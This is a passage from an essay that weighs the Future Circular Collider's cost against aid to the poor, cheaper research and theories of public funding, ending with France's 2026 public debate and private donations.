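One could try to estimate the rate from intuition. Some people might let one stranger die so that humanity could learn what dark matter is, but very few would let 380,000 die. One could also look at the risks that societies already accept. Nine workers died building the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a railway tunnel under the Alps, and digging 91 kilometres around Geneva would be dangerous too. But people accept similar risks for motorways and office blocks, so accepting them for research doesn't show that people are especially willing to sacrifice lives for knowledge.

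The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, $19 billion is worth only about 1,500 lives, and it is much easier to believe that understanding the universe is worth that many. But the figure reflects what Americans will pay to reduce their own risks, which depends on how rich they are. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally can't use it when the same money would save hundreds of times as many children elsewhere.

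Rashdall's ranking of knowledge above pleasure does little to support spending on the collider, because a child who dies loses the chance of both. If each person's own understanding is what matters, as Hurka mainly holds, 380,000 children who grow up and go to school may well add more of it than a few thousand physicists. On Nagel's view, a few people's understanding can matter a great deal, but to justify the collider it would have to matter more than all those children's lives.

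Other philosophers consider whether people have enough, rather than simply adding up the good on each side. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that having enough matters morally and having equal amounts does not, and some later writers give priority to anyone below that threshold. Taken strictly, this priority rules out a collider as long as money could help somebody who lacks food or medicine, and it would have ruled out the count's microscope too. A milder version gives basic needs extra weight, but then we need an exchange rate again. A government could apply the threshold only to its own citizens, and Switzerland might meet it, but the government would then have to explain why children abroad don't have the same claim to help.

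Ordinary opinion is probably closest to the view that aid is a duty with limits. Liam Murphy argued in 2000 that each of us must do our fair share, meaning what we would have to do if everyone helped, and needn't make up for people who don't. Singer had already considered a version of this, on which nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough. He replied that not everyone will give, so anyone who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering. Murphy can agree and still deny that we are obliged to give more. His view is harder to defend when two children are drowning in a pond and the only other passer-by walks away, because it seems wrong to save one and go home.

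A rough measure of a government's fair share is the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In 2024 only three of CERN's members met it: Norway, Sweden and Denmark. On this view, those three could help to build a collider without neglecting the poor. Britain gave 0.5 per cent, so it would owe the poor a further £5 billion or more a year. Giving its likely annual share of the collider's construction costs as aid instead would cover less than a thirtieth of that.

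### More knowledge for the same money

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the U.S. gave up on Nobel Prize research* (2013), Steven Weinberg appeared on a radio show during the fight over the SSC with a congressman who said that he wasn't against spending on science but that the country had to set priorities. When Weinberg explained that the SSC would help us learn the laws of nature and asked whether that deserved a high priority, the congressman answered "No".

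Sabine Hossenfelder is a physicist who cares about the laws of nature as much as Weinberg did, so other physicists can't easily dismiss her. In *The World Doesn't Need a New Gigantic Particle Collider* (Scientific American, 2020), she argues that the Future Circular Collider would be a poor way to learn those laws. Earlier colliders had a good chance of finding something because physicists knew their list of particles was incomplete, but the Higgs boson completed it. She says investigating the Standard Model's unresolved questions would take energies at least ten billion times higher than even the second machine planned for its tunnel could reach. The collider might find dark matter, but there is no particular reason to expect it in that energy range. She would spend the money on cheaper experiments, such as very precise low-energy measurements, and on technology that could make later colliders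 smaller.

Anyone who wants a collider because knowledge is good in itself has to answer this, and it isn't enough to say that knowledge and lives are hard to compare. Hossenfelder also suggests an international centre for climate predictions, costing $1 billion over ten years, but her argument for it is mainly about usefulness.

Other kinds of science are cheaper too. In *The high price of big science*, Dodwell objects to such spending on behalf of people who lack clean water, but the column's figures can also be used to compare scientific projects. The Rosetta mission, which orbited a comet and put a lander on it, cost €1.4 billion, so the collider's price would pay for eleven such missions.

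In Edge's *Scientists Ought to Know Everything Scientifically Knowable*, the science writer Ed Regis complains that particle physics means paying "more and more money for less and less knowledge". He is right that costs have risen. Wilson's accelerator cost about $250 million, or a little over $2 billion today, and the new collider would cost more than eight times that adjusted figure. Experiments at Wilson's laboratory went on to discover three of the particles in the Standard Model, while the new collider may not discover any particles.

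Whether the knowledge gained from new machines is shrinking depends on how we measure it. A single measurement that revealed what underlies the Standard Model could be worth more than the discovery of several new particles. Forecasts of what a machine will find can also be too pessimistic. In 1995 Kevles described the LHC's chance of finding the Higgs boson as small, but experiments there found it in 2012.

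Regis thinks it was just as well that Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, since a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider, found the Higgs boson anyway. But the smaller machine cost more than $10 billion, so America saved money by letting others make the discovery, while the world as a whole saved much less.

Physicists in other fields had made a similar case against the SSC. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied condensed matter, which includes solids and liquids, told Congress that the laws of his field were as fundamental as those of particle physics. He also thought particle physicists received about ten times as much federal money per head as other physicists. If he was right on both points, spending the same money on other fields of physics could have produced more knowledge that was equally fundamental.

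Robert Park of the American Physical Society was sure that the SSC was taking money from other research. "How could it not?" he asked in The Scientist's *More for SSC*. But after the SSC was cancelled, very little of that money went back. The Energy Department's basic energy sciences programme, which funds much of condensed matter research, faced a proposed 6 per cent cut the following year. By 1996 its budget had only returned to its 1994 level, before adjusting for inflation, while fusion research lost more than a third of its money in a single year, according to AIP's *In Perspective* (1995). Appell's *Weinberg's Crisis of Big Science* (2012) quotes Weinberg's complaint that none of the money saved went to other sciences.

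Weinberg also had a scientific answer to people who wanted cheaper experiments. According to *Weinberg on the Crisis of Big Science*, he argued that particle physics will find it hard to progress without higher energies. This argument supports the proton collider that might be built later, but does little to support the electron-positron collider that the member states will vote on, which would not reach higher energies than the LHC.

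The best argument for that machine is that precise measurements can reveal things that no collider has yet produced. In the early 1990s, physicists at CERN's previous collider measured the Z boson so exactly that they could estimate the mass of the top quark, which nobody had seen. Fermilab found it in 1995 at about that mass. But physicists then had strong reasons to believe that the top quark existed, and they have no such confidence about any particular new particle today.

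Small experiments can use the same method. In 2023 physicists in Colorado used trapped molecules to test whether the electron's charge is perfectly round. They found no sign of lopsidedness, which would have been evidence of new particles, possibly including some too heavy for the LHC to make. Such experiments cost a tiny fraction of what a collider does, but each is sensitive only to certain kinds of particle, and none can measure the Higgs boson in any detail. Hossenfelder doesn't estimate how much knowledge €16.2 billion worth of them would produce. The first few dozen might teach us much more for the money than the last few hundred.

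About €10.5 billion of the new collider's cost could come from CERN's existing budget. If the member states rejected the collider but kept up their contributions, CERN could spend that sum on other experiments. CERN's defenders therefore can't rely on the SSC, for which Congress had to find new money every year, to argue that other physicists would never see the money. CERN's physicists need to show that the collider would teach us more than those experiments would.

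## Whether the state may tax people for it

A charity has to persuade people to give, but the state can fine people who refuse to pay their taxes, so it needs a justification for scientific spending that doesn't depend on taxpayers sharing the scientists' enthusiasm. If CERN's physicists showed that the Future Circular Collider would teach us more than anything else the same money could buy, a bus driver in Lyon who doesn't care what the universe is made of could believe them, agree that the knowledge is good in itself, and still ask why she has to pay for it.

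Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, an objection that applies to public hospitals as much as to colliders. Most people who resent paying for particle physics are content to pay for hospitals. The philosopher John Rawls explained how someone could consistently object to one and accept the other.

### Rawls's exchange branch

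In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls divided public spending into spending that justice requires, such as on courts, and spending that is optional. Everyone has to pay for the required spending because everyone benefits from living in a just society. Pamuk points out that the arts and sciences are the only specific examples Rawls gave of optional spending.

Rawls argued that the state may not justify optional spending, such as subsidies for universities or opera, "on the grounds that these institutions are intrinsically valuable" if some taxpayers get nothing comparable in return. He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it or what they would care about. He thought they wouldn't let the state promote one ideal of life at everybody's expense, because they might not share that ideal.

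Citizens could still use the government to buy such things together. Rawls proposed a separate part of government, the "exchange branch", which would present each project with a plan for dividing its cost. A project could go ahead only if everybody accepted both the project and the plan. He took this rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had proposed it in 1896. Unanimity is easier to reach because people who don't want a project needn't pay towards it.

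Suppose a country of three citizens is considering a telescope that costs €90. The discoveries would be worth €80 to Ana, €40 to Ben and nothing to Carl. The total, €120, is more than the cost, but if each had to pay €30, Carl would veto the project. The exchange branch could instead charge 75 cents for every euro of benefit. Ana would pay €60, Ben €30 and Carl nothing, and nobody would have a reason to object.

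To work out these bills, the branch has to ask people what the telescope is worth to them, and they may not tell the truth:

| What Ana and Ben declare | Ana pays | Ben pays | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest (€80 and €40) | €60 | €30 | €20 | €10 |
| Only Ben understates (€80 and €20) | €72 | €18 | €8 | €22 |
| Only Ana understates (€60 and €40) | €54 | €36 | €26 | €4 |
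| Both understate (€60 and €20) | No telescope | No telescope | €0 | €0 |

Each does better by understating their benefit if the other is honest. If both understate it, the declared benefits total only €80, and the country goes without a telescope worth €120 to its citizens.

In a country of three, Ana might guess what Ben was doing and tell the truth to save the project. But CERN's member states have 380 million adults, and no single person's answer would affect whether the collider went ahead. Anyone who wanted to save money should therefore say that it was worth nothing to them, and officials couldn't distinguish these people from the ones who really didn't care. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Pamuk concludes that the unanimity rule would leave public goods underfunded. (People who answer surveys about their willingness to pay have less reason to hold back, since nobody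 collects the money.)

Wicksell would have accepted near-unanimity in practice. His unanimity rule also works better among a few governments than among millions of people, because each government knows that its refusal may stop the project. In 1968 Britain declined to join CERN's plan for a large new accelerator, and joined only after the laboratory produced a cheaper design.

### A fair vote

The British philosopher Brian Barry thought people should settle such disagreements the way they settle other political ones. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he wrote that citizens may argue from their own ideas of what is good and then decide by a fair procedure, such as majority rule. Ana could say that understanding the stars is worth paying for even if nothing useful comes of it. If she and Ben outvoted Carl, he would have to pay his €30.

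On this view, making Carl pay is justified because the procedure gave nobody's ideals a special advantage. He also has reason to accept the procedure, because he will win other votes. He helps to pay for Ana's telescope this year and she helps to pay for his football stadium next year, whereas under Wicksell's rule they might get neither.

Majorities can still make the wrong choice. If the telescope were worth only €35 each to Ana and Ben, they would vote for it at €30 each, although it would cost €90 and be worth only €70 in total. If it were worth €100 to Ana and €20 to Ben, Ben and Carl would vote it down, although it would be worth €120. Trading votes can correct some of these mistakes, since Ana could offer to support something Ben wanted in return for his vote.

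Another difficulty is that Carl may never win. Pamuk notes that Barry's argument assumes everyone has a reasonable chance of sometimes being in the majority. Someone who pays for universities, opera and physics for forty years while his own town never gets its swimming pool has a fair complaint about the system, even if each vote was properly conducted.

Rawls later adopted a similar position. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he dropped the requirement of unanimity for optional spending and allowed voters to appeal to their own convictions about what is worthwhile. He wrote that voters could choose to spend heavily on "grand projects in art and science", provided that their society had first achieved "fundamental justice".

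The condition that justice come before spending on physics is more workable if it means that voters may not spend money they already owe to someone else, such as money for a decent school in every district. A government could then build a collider while some injustice remained, but it couldn't close schools to do it. If the condition required perfect justice, nobody could ever build a collider, because no country is perfectly just.

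If Barry and the later Rawls are right, physicists may appeal to the intrinsic value of knowledge to persuade voters, but that value doesn't entitle them to public money. On their view, Congress was entitled to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider even if the knowledge would have been worth the price. And if voters choose to build a collider for a bad reason, such as national vanity, the state may still tax people for it.

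### The perfectionist reply

Perfectionists think the state can justify a tax more directly, by showing that what it pays for is worthwhile. Joseph Raz gave the most influential version of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, it runs as follows:

1. Governments should help people to live good lives.
2. In a modern society, a good life is one that people choose for themselves from worthwhile options.
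3. Many worthwhile options exist only if a society supports them collectively.
4. So a government may tax people to support them.

Raz asks for an adequate range of options, which doesn't have to include every good one. If nobody builds accelerators, someone who would love to be a particle physicist can't become one. But a country without a collider still has astronomers, chemists and violinists, so a talented student there has plenty of worthwhile lives to choose from. Raz's argument is therefore a better defence of having some science than of having any particular machine.

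Raz also points out that subsidising an activity is much gentler than forcing people to take part in it. Nobody would make Carl look through the telescope. A liberal can reply that the state still makes him pay for it. That is true of every tax, including the one Carl pays after losing a vote. But Barry can at least tell Carl that the system will sometimes work in his favour, while the perfectionist has to tell him that Ana's ideals are better than his.

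Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that state subsidies for worthwhile activities are insulting, because they imply that citizens can't be trusted to spend their own money well. This may be a good objection to subsidising opera tickets to improve people's taste. It works less well against a collider, since hardly anyone expects building one to improve taxpayers. However good a citizen's judgement, the small part of a collider they could pay for alone would produce no physics.

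Liberals also argue that reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, so the state shouldn't take sides. Joseph Chan, who defended a moderate perfectionism in 2000, replied that reasonable people disagree about justice too, and states tax them for the sake of justice anyway. Quong answers that people who disagree about justice usually share some commitment to freedom and fairness and differ over what follows from it, while people who disagree about the good life may have no common starting point.

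I expect that is true of some religious disagreements, but people who argue about colliders often share a starting point. Many opponents say that understanding the universe is worthwhile and that other things matter more. A perfectionist can fairly tell them that the state is not imposing an ideal they reject. But they object to the price, and showing that an activity is worthwhile doesn't show that it is worth €16.2 billion.

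Ronald Dworkin looked for a middle way in an essay on whether a liberal state can support art, published in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He argued that we inherited a rich culture and ought to leave it at least as rich for later generations, without deciding for them which parts are best. The same argument could apply to physics. Later generations will inherit existing discoveries whether or not CERN builds another collider, but they might not inherit people who know how to build one. Dworkin's argument would therefore support preserving that skill, which might cost much less than building another collider.

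### What a democracy needs to know

Pamuk accepts that the state shouldn't tax people for an ideal they don't share unless they have settled on it democratically, but thinks Rawls was wrong to class science with opera. Modern governments and their critics both treat science as the authority on matters of fact, which gives all citizens an interest in it, whether or not they value knowledge for its own sake.

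Pamuk describes three kinds of political interest in science. Dictatorships and democracies alike need science to make policies that work. Citizens need a source of knowledge independent of the government so that they can check what officials tell them. When French authorities played down the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a group of citizens founded a laboratory, CRIIRAD, to measure it. Scientists also influence which problems a country notices and what it can do about them. For years, climate scientists concentrated on the causes and effects of warming, and research on how to adapt to it fell behind, which left politicians with fewer options when they needed them.

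Some of this research may be a matter of justice. Pamuk argues that if a state has a duty to do something, it also has a duty to do what is necessary for it. A state that owes treatment to people with a rare disease may therefore owe them research into a cure, and one that must protect people from floods may have to pay for climate science. Finding this research dull doesn't entitle the bus driver to refuse to contribute. Pamuk acknowledges that in practice it will often be unclear whether a line of research would help a government do its duty.

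Parts of physics and astronomy pass this test. Governments need to know which asteroids might hit the Earth, when a solar storm could damage the power grid, and how much radiation is safe. Citizens who distrust a nuclear operator need physicists who don't work for it.

The case for the Future Circular Collider is much weaker. No government would change a policy if the Higgs boson turned out to decay slightly more often than expected. CRIIRAD's founders could measure fallout with physics that scientists had understood for decades. A collider would train people who might later advise a regulator or challenge one, but so would many cheaper experiments. The case for cosmology is similarly weak. Schools should teach children roughly how old the universe is, but astronomers already know its age to within about one per cent.

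Pamuk's argument also gives a reason to be wary of very large machines. Pamuk wants governments to protect variety and dissent among scientists, for example by reserving money for unconventional approaches. Once a government has paid for a collider, it has a strong reason to keep paying for the kind of physics that uses it.

Justice may therefore require spending on climate science. Voters may choose to pay for colliders, as they may for opera, but they do no wrong if they refuse.

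### Ducks on Fox News

American conservatives often ridicule research that sounds silly. In 2011 Fox News ran a story headed "Your tax dollars at work: shrimp on treadmills", and in 2013 it asked whether a Yale study of duck penises was "an appropriate use of taxpayer money". The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded both. The duck grant was about $385,000, or roughly an eighth of a cent per American.

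Pamuk describes the different ways the scientists defended themselves. Patricia Brennan, who studied the ducks, emphasised the importance of funding basic research in general. David Scholnick, who studied the shrimp, linked the health of sea animals to the safety of seafood. He also wrote that the treadmill had cost $47.

If a viewer still didn't want to pay, the early Rawls would have to agree with him and return his eighth of a cent. Barry could reply that Congress had approved the foundation's budget, that other people were paying for things the viewer liked, and that he was free to vote for somebody who would cut the budget. Barry's answer is a good one, but it doesn't protect Brennan if the viewer's side wins.

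A perfectionist would defend the duck research by what it found. Brennan's work suggests that the genitals of male and female ducks evolved in competition with each other over which male fathers the ducklings. That explains something about evolution well beyond ducks, and the explanation is plausibly worth an eighth of a cent to anyone. But if the viewer says it is worth nothing to him, the perfectionist can only insist that he should value it.

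Scholnick's link to food safety would interest Pamuk, but it is weak, and the duck study is even less useful to policymakers. Pamuk has a better reason for protecting both. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed large cuts to climate research, saying the research conflicted with the country's energy needs. If a government can cancel any study it finds ridiculous, it can use the same power to cancel studies whose findings it dislikes. Citizens who want to hold officials to account therefore have an interest in letting scientists choose among small projects, even if some of the choices look odd. Polanyi also wanted scientists to have this freedom, but because he thought it would lead to more discoveries.

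These defences work partly because the sums are tiny. Nobody can examine every grant this small, and a system that funds thousands of them will produce some that sound absurd. Pamuk accepts that citizens can rightly ask for a special justification when research is especially expensive and far removed from what they want. The collider would cost about 49,000 times as much as the duck study, so CERN can't ask taxpayers to overlook it for the sake of the funding system.

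### The French public debate of 2026

Residents of France had an unusual opportunity to ask for that justification from 2 June to 1 October 2026, when the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), an independent authority, held a debate on the Future Circular Collider. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) reports that CERN and the French grid operator RTE, which would supply the electricity, jointly requested the debate. Switzerland held its own consultation at the same time.

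The debate covered whether to build the collider at all, the alternatives, and what would happen without it. It was not a referendum, and CPDP's *La science et nous* (2026), a transcript of the meeting in Lyon on 17 June, records the organisers' promise to report every argument and give it the same weight whether one person or a thousand had made it. Seventeen organisations and other contributors reviewed CERN's description of the project and listed what they thought was missing.

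More than 2,400 people came to the meetings in the public debate on CERN's future collider (Terra, *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*, 2026). The Lyon meeting had 50 people in the hall and 110 online, and 90 joined a webinar on whether to build the collider (CPDP, *Le projet du Cern*, 2026). The organisers also recruited about thirty people aged 18 to 28 to consider the relationship between science and society.

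At the Lyon meeting, Johannes Gutleber of CERN made an argument much like Wilson's. He said that people had observed the sky systematically for 4,000 years, and that societies had always chosen to spend part of their resources on understanding the universe as well as on their immediate needs. Alain Schuhl of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, appealed to usefulness and national independence. He traced the messenger RNA vaccines to research in the 1960s and warned that a country that stopped producing ideas would depend on foreign ones. He also complained that French spending on research and development had stayed at 2.2 per cent of national income for thirty years, while Germany's had risen from 2.1 to 3.3 per cent.

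Nathalie Garel, who works for an association that houses people in severe poverty, asked why the collider should come before emergencies that France already couldn't afford to deal with. She wanted examples of vital research that only this machine would make possible. Hugo Paris of Sciences Citoyennes, a group that campaigns for public involvement in research, worried that such a large investment would draw students and money away from other subjects. He also said that comparing total costs with total benefits can hide that some people pay more and others gain more, an objection Carl could also have made to the telescope.

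Lancelot Forestier, a councillor from Neydens, a village near the planned tunnel, raised a problem for any defence based on fair procedures. He said that 15 per cent of people in the nearby town of Saint-Julien-en-Genevois are poor, that they would get nothing from the collider in the short or the long run, and that they had no time for public meetings because they were trying to make their money last the month. If people like this lose every vote about culture and science and can't take part in the discussion either, Barry's promise that they will get their turn means little to them.

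CNDP's *Enquête citoyenne* (2026) analyses 111 replies to a questionnaire that the young panel circulated, including 29 from panel members. The respondents were mostly young people and their friends and relatives, so their answers don't represent French opinion. But the replies show a disagreement about priorities, since respondents generally accepted that the science was valuable but questioned whether it should come before health or the climate. Nearly all of them rated usefulness to society as a top priority for research, while scientific interest was more often rated "fairly important". One wrote that understanding matters more than benefiting immediately from discoveries. Another doubted that knowledge about matter on a tiny scale would help to prevent our extinction.

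A large majority wanted scientists, politicians and citizens to set research priorities together. Some disagreed, including one who remarked that citizens become "experts" after reading something on Twitter. Others answered that if a decision is too complicated for the public, it should be explained better.

Opponents criticised the debate as well as the collider. In September, 80 French and Swiss elected officials demanded more transparency and raised environmental concerns (Terra, 2026, *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur*). Noé21 published a complaint that citizens could ask questions but had no right to refuse the project. The CERN Council has that right. Each member state's government appoints two delegates to the Council, and both of Switzerland's are scientists.

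This criticism is partly fair. Barry's procedure requires an argument and then a vote, and the French debate included only the argument. But the governments that appoint the delegates answer to parliaments, which also approve the money. The French parliament's office for science and technology had examined a briefing on the collider in October 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 214* (2025). Still, voters influence the Council only indirectly, and particle physics is unlikely to decide an election in any of the 25 member states.

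On 6 October 2026 a coalition of opponents in Geneva launched a campaign to change the canton's constitution so that its people would vote on any official opinion the canton gives about CERN's building projects (La Télé's *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC*, 2026). The result would be advisory. Such a vote would be a reasonable way to find out whether people in Geneva will tolerate the construction, but a poor way to decide whether to tax Germans and Italians, who would pay far more of the bill and have no say in the vote.

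The commission scheduled its assessment of the debate for 3 December 2026. CERN and RTE then have until early March to say whether they will abandon the project, change it or continue as planned. The debate can influence that reply, but the Council will make the decision, in 2028 at the earliest.

### Paying for it privately

If private donors paid for the Future Circular Collider, the bus driver would have no complaint about her taxes. Astronomy has precedents for private funding. A Rockefeller gift of $6 million in 1928 paid for the telescope on Palomar Mountain in California, which was the largest in the world for about a quarter of a century. But private pledges for the collider so far total €860 million, only about 5 per cent of its construction cost.

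Small donations could in theory cover the rest. About two thirds of people in the largest willingness-to-pay survey said they would support a new collider. If the same share of adults in CERN's member states gave €65 each, they could build it without taxing anybody. But each of them would share in the discoveries whether or not they gave. An organiser could promise to refund donations if the appeal fell short, so that people wouldn't worry about wasting their money, but they would still be tempted to let others pay.

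Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to a charity, university or research institute of their choice. Their bill is the same whatever they choose, so they gain nothing by hiding what they care about. However, the scheme distributes only about half a billion euros a year. Its biggest recipient is a foundation for cancer research, and particle physics might do poorly under such a scheme.

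Private money would also leave some problems unsolved. Pamuk worries that rich donors can shape a country's research without winning a majority, and suggests that governments may need to spend more on whatever the donors neglect. Donors can also influence how public money is spent. If a pledge of 5 per cent of a project's cost helps persuade governments to provide the other 95, the donors have influenced 19 times as much money as they gave. Where donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, other taxpayers bear part of the cost without having voted for it.

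Running the collider would also cost money, which the German research ministry expected to come to more than €1.4 billion a year. A government that accepted a free collider might find it very hard to refuse to pay for the electricity. The people of Haute-Savoie would have the same lorries and building sites outside their homes whoever paid.
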